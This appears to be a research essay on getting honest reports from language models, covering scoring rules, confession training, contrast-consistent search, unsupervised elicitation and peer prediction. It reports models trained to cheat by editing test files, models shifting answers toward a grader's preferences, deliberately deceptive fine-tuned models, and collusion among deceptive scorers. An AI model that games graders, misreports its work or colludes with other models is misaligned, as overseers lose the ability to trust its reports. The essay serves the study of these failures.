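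Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one style of coding, the average shift was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

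These experiments are the best evidence so far on how models choose between a grader and the people they work for, but o3 is now an old model, most of the tasks were short, and the trend comes from one training run. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, although this is less likely to explain a difference between early and late versions that were given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also report signs of similar behavior in newer models. For example, when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

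None of this directly measures whether a model reports its credences, but it does bear on the choice between the two readings of immodesty. Of the models in this section, a reward-seeking model most resembles the paid forecaster, because it considers what will score well and acts accordingly. If it believes that a grader knows the truth and will apply a strictly proper score, the theorems imply that it will report its credences. If it believes that the grader can be fooled, the same reasoning leads it to say what will fool the grader. If it believes that no grader is present, the theorems imply nothing about what it will report. So the more closely a model satisfies the theory's assumptions about choice, the more its honesty may depend on what it expects the grader to do.

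Broader training may not solve this. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because thinking about reward helps in every task while narrower habits help only in some. In the model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward becomes dominant if training is varied enough. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the trend in o3. Reporting one's beliefs is also a general strategy, and it would spread just as well if every grader had the correct answer.

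### Rewarding a confession separately

When a single reward covers everything a model writes, training can accidentally discourage the model from admitting failure. If an attempt fails, the algorithm makes the whole response less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. Feng and colleagues found that this effect worked against admissions in all 517 groups of responses where it could arise. In a small pilot, exempting the admission from the penalty raised the rate of admissions by 19 percentage points on average, though later experiments didn't show that it made separate runs reliably more alike.

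A natural remedy is to grade the confession separately. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a confession after the main answer and rewarded its honesty regardless of how well the model had done the task. The models rarely failed to confess to misbehavior. If cheating on a programming test earns a point and the model keeps that point whether or not it confesses, confessing doesn't lower its reward. Giving tact a bonus that doesn't vary with the stated probability follows the same principle.

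The confession still needs a grader, so Premise 4 applies again. Suppose a confession earns a point if it matches the grader's verdict on whether the model cheated, and the grader catches a certain kind of cheating 30% of the time. When a model has cheated in this way, admitting it earns 0.3 points on average and denying it earns 0.7. The best-scoring confession is again a prediction of the grader's verdict. The grader would do better by reading the confession first, because it is much easier to check a fault that someone has pointed out than to find it. If the grader can verify every true admission, admitting earns 1 point and denying still earns 0.7. Confessions therefore have an advantage over grading answers alone, except for misbehavior that the grader couldn't recognize even after reading the confession.

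Some evidence suggests that this kind of honesty carries over to new situations. *Split Personality Training* reports that Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* itself puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that developers switch off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behavior. Confession training, by contrast, adjusts the same parameters that produce the answers.

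A sincere confession is also only as accurate as the model's knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models and asked how they would behave. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behavior was only 0.04, rising to 0.22 when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior. The models also understated their harmful behavior, and their correct predictions seemed to come from knowledge of AI assistants in general. Confessions may be more accurate than these predictions, since describing what one has just done is probably easier than predicting what one would do.

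Agolli (2026) explains in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* why rewarding a model when its answers and its assessments of them agree can backfire as a way to improve self-knowledge. In one example, an agent correctly infers from a program's source code that attackers could exploit it. A reliable reviewer then warns, wrongly in this case, that investigations like this one are usually flawed. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion. That could be a virtue if whatever sustains the belief draws on signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't use.

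Rewarding the agent for agreement between its conclusions and its self-assessments could make it abandon a correct conclusion or approve of everything it concludes. Agolli would instead let a negative assessment prompt the agent to check again or qualify its report, without forcing it to withdraw its finding. The agent believes that the program is vulnerable and also believes that it isn't justified in thinking so. A developer who wants honest reports would need both beliefs, but a single probability would convey only one of them, even under a proper scoring rule.

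## What can be scored when nobody knows the answer?

A scoring rule can grade a probability only once somebody knows the truth. Nobody may ever learn the answers to some of the questions people would most like to ask a very capable model, such as whether a program hides a fault that no engineer would notice. Premise 4 then fails, and scoring the model against an expert's opinion instead trains it to predict the expert. Researchers have tried comparing a model's answers with each other, or with other models' answers, as substitutes for the truth.

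### Improving probabilities without labels

The dominance theorem applies even when nobody knows the answer. The farmer with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would score better with 0.6 and 0.4, whether or not it rains. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore treats tests of coherence as a complement to proper scores, which can be calculated only when the outcome is known.

Bets are another way to measure incoherence. If the farmer bets at prices equal to her credences, she pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) trains language models against a program that looks for Dutch books, and penalizes the model by the program's guaranteed profit.

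No program can feasibly check a large set of statements for full coherence, so this program checks small groups of related statements. Dragonevskiy proves that moving to the nearest probabilities that pass these checks lowers the summed Brier loss, a measure of inaccuracy, in every possible world, even if the new probabilities would fail other checks.

Before training, the program could win up to 0.15 per unit staked from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly by asking about a statement's negation or by asking the same question in another format. Training cut its profit on negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to every statement and to its negation never loses a bet of this kind.

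Adding a term for calibration prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. However, Dragonevskiy's design applies that term to questions with checkable answers, so the method again requires an answer key. A model can also be coherent at the opposite extreme. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent partly because it was almost certain of most of its answers. Dragonevskiy also notes that the method does not address factual hallucination.

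### The two terms of contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to find truth through coherence works on a model's activations instead of its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They wrote out each yes/no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. A probe then turned each set of activations into a probability that the answer was right. Call these probabilities y and n. The probe learned by minimizing the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

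- Consistency: (y + n − 1)²
- Confidence: the square of y or n, whichever is smaller

Accuracy theory supports the consistency term, because moving y and n to the nearest coherent pair is guaranteed to reduce their summed Brier loss by exactly half that term.

The theory gives no such support to the confidence term. Suppose the model's credence in "Yes" is 0.6:

| y and n | Consistency term | Confidence term | Expected Brier loss, summed |
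|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.18 |

Moving the probe's outputs from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 improves both the training loss and the expected Brier loss. Moving them on to 0.99 and 0.01 almost eliminates the training loss but makes the expected Brier loss much worse. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the CCS loss is not strictly proper, and that training will push the probe towards 0.99 and 0.01 whatever the model's credences are. At best, we can learn from the probe which answer the model favors, but not how strongly.

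Burns and colleagues needed the confidence term because otherwise the probe could minimize its loss by giving 0.5 to everything. The term penalizes uncertainty, so it is stricter than the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, though they also suggest reading it as that law. Someone who gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails accepts the law, and shows it by making the two numbers add up to 1, but the confidence term would still penalize her for being undecided.

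In the last two rows of the table, the probe gives opposite answers but has the same loss. CCS sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't establish which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labelings on the test questions and reported the accuracy of the better one, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for favoring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS looked especially promising for detecting dishonesty in an experiment where the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

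Levinstein and Herrmann then tried the method on LLaMA 30b, using simple facts and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. One probe averaged 0.99 on sentences without a negation and 0.01 on sentences with one. It had learned to detect the word "not", which made it consistent and confident because each pair contained exactly one negated sentence.

### Whose answers are they?

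Better data preparation might hide the negations. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many properties besides truth are coherent. They give the example of a probe that detects whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed". The probabilities that a sentence has and lacks this property must add up to 1.

That example is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure chemical, so neither a claim about it nor the claim's negation is commonly believed. The probe would give both a low probability, and the consistency term would penalize the probe. A probe that tracked the opinions of a character with a settled view on every question would avoid this penalty. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can end up tracking whether a character in the prompt agrees with a statement.

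The model that labels code after training on an engineer's verdicts has the same problem. An honest model and an evaluation simulator disagree about a subtle fault, but both can be perfectly coherent. If the engineer's opinions are coherent, asking about more combinations of statements wouldn't distinguish the two models.

### Labels that predict each other

A later method gets much better results by asking for more than logical consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true/false labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. They call the method internal coherence maximization, and it tries to maximize:

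α × Σ ln (probability of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The weight α sets how much predictability counts toward the score. The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, keeping every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. Labeling two different answers to the same sum as true, for example, would be a contradiction.

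The first part of the formula is a log score, but the algorithm chooses both the targets and the evidence used to predict them. It could score very well by calling every claim true, much as a model can improve its Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels:

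| Task | Labels found by the algorithm | Correct labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |

On a third task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached about 80%, compared with 60% for people. The first result is encouraging because a model that merely adopted popular opinion would do badly on common misconceptions.

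However, the axioms of probability contribute little to this success. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, results on misconceptions became only moderately worse. They attribute most of the success to mutual predictability, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes such methods as semi-supervised when all of training is counted. The method can bring out a concept that is already salient to the model, but it can't supply a new one. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

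It therefore matters whether truth is the concept most natural to a model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several techniques, including CCS, which is related to Wen and colleagues' method but takes less compute. They took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one solution chosen at random. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points for most methods, while a note that some character agreed with the solution lowered it by more than 10 points for most.

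Another test used a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Most methods were also about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. Combining several probes, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that people would not notice such failures in practice, because they would use these methods where they had no labels to check them against.

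Consistency may be more useful for removing irrelevant variation than for finding the truth. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same item under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No", or "A" or "B". Since the item stayed the same, they attributed the changes in the models' activations to the instructions. Most of these changes lay along a few directions, typically about eight, which they removed from a probe.

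The probe's score is how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.815 when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct and 0.650 when the prompt asked whether it was incorrect. Removing the directions raised the second score to 0.802. On questions about whether a response was safe, removing them raised the score from 0.480 to 0.891.

So a model's answer can become unreliable while its activations still contain a good judgment. But only the search for the directions works without labels. Jang and colleagues fitted the main probe to correct labels, which nobody has for subtle faults in code. They also fitted a probe to the model's own ordinary answers. That probe can recover what the model would normally say when a confusing instruction interferes, but this doesn't help if the model normally says what the engineer wants to hear.

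### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction, the second substitute, comes from economics. It scores people's answers by how well they help to predict what others will say.

Suppose half the programs a company receives are faulty. Two models inspect each one, and each forms an impression that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their impressions match 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. One model, the source, reports first. An expert who knows these figures then forecasts what the other model, the target, will say. The source's score is:

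ln (expert's probability for the target's answer after reading the source) − ln (the same probability before)

Before reading the source's report, the expert gives each answer 0.5. Afterwards it gives 0.68 to the answer that the source gave and 0.32 to the other. The source therefore gains 0.31 if the target agrees and loses 0.45 if it doesn't. If the target reports sincerely, the source can expect:

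| What the source reports | Chance that the target agrees | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own impression | 68% | 0.07 |
| "Faulty" every time | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of its impression | 32% | −0.21 |

The source does best to be sincere, even though nobody ever finds out whether the program works. A source that suspects a fault has credence 0.68 that the target will report one. The expert's forecast that the target will report a fault is 0.68 if the source says "faulty" and 0.32 if it says "correct". The source's report therefore determines the forecast, and because the log score is strictly proper, the source expects the forecast that matches its own credence to score best. Sincerity is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being insincere if the others are sincere.

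Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, replaces the expert with the participants' own forecasts. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Participants receive a proper score for their predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

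This can reward a minority. Suppose 70% of people say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 30% say it is invisible, but they know the popular belief and expect 80% to say "visible". "Invisible" is far more common than people predicted, so it scores 0.89, while "visible" scores −0.22.

Sincerity is an equilibrium because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who holds a view usually expects it to be more common than others do. The argument requires that people start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Prelec designed the serum for subjective questions, and it rewards people for saying what they think, whether or not they are right.

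### A very small expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Their score has the same form as the one in the code example, summed over all choices of source, target and expert. The models wrote out their reasoning, so the expert had to predict a long passage of text instead of a single word.

For the training experiment, the researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To undo this, they collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models whose answers it helped score. They then used DPO to train the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer with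 a low-scoring one. The questions came from 85 subjects, and the training never used their answer keys.

The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. It did better than models trained on a judge's ratings of each answer, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, such judges did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the size of the expert.

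Qiu and colleagues explain why a weak expert is an advantage by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone learns little from a witness, so her predictions are about as accurate whether the witness lies or tells the truth. A juror who can't work it out has to rely on the witness, so a lie makes her predictions much less accurate and the liar is penalized more.

The experiment shows that peer prediction can undo a kind of deception that the researchers had introduced themselves. Whether it would improve an ordinary model is less clear, and Qiu and colleagues report that the same training had little effect on Llama when they hadn't made it deceptive first. When they compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models served as expert and participants.

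### Collusion and shared mistakes

Peer prediction makes sincerity an equilibrium, but not the only one. If both code inspectors always report the opposite of their impressions, and the expert learns to expect this, they score as well as if they were sincere. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium scores higher than sincerity, but others can score the same. They also say that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

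One experiment varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when only one of the four was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when at least half were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a participant generally scored higher by being honest than by joining the deceivers. Peer prediction also worked with models from different families and with a model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people, so it does more than reward similar answers.

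A harder problem is that models can agree without colluding. The proof that sincerity scores best assumes that participants' only information is their own answers to the question. Suppose the two inspectors can also see whether a program is neatly laid out, that half of programs are, and that neatness has nothing to do with faults. If both call every messy program faulty and every neat one sound, and the expert knows it, their answers always match. Each then scores ln (1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.69, on every program, about ten times the score for sincerity. This could happen without the models intending to collude, because training would reinforce whatever made their answers predictable. Peer prediction could then reward models for reporting neatness instead of faults, much as CCS picked out a character's opinion instead of the truth.

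Shared mistakes are a problem even if every participant is sincere. Under the theorem, a participant should report its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the participants all learned from the same engineer and all miss the same subtle faults, their answers will still predict one another well. The code example assumed independent errors, but the errors of four copies of one Llama model are far from independent.

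In a second theorem, Qiu and colleagues show that when participants start from different priors, sincerity is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. The more their priors can differ, the more participants and experts are needed. The training experiment used four copies of one model and a single expert, which is far from meeting that condition, so its result has to be judged without the theorem's support.

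Their comparisons with answer keys suggest that shared mistakes matter in practice. Across topics in mathematics, average peer-prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models tended to score best on the topics they most often got wrong. The choice of expert also mattered. For individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. An ordinary judge of that size did better than either, at 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, which helps only if the same expert also does best on questions nobody can check.
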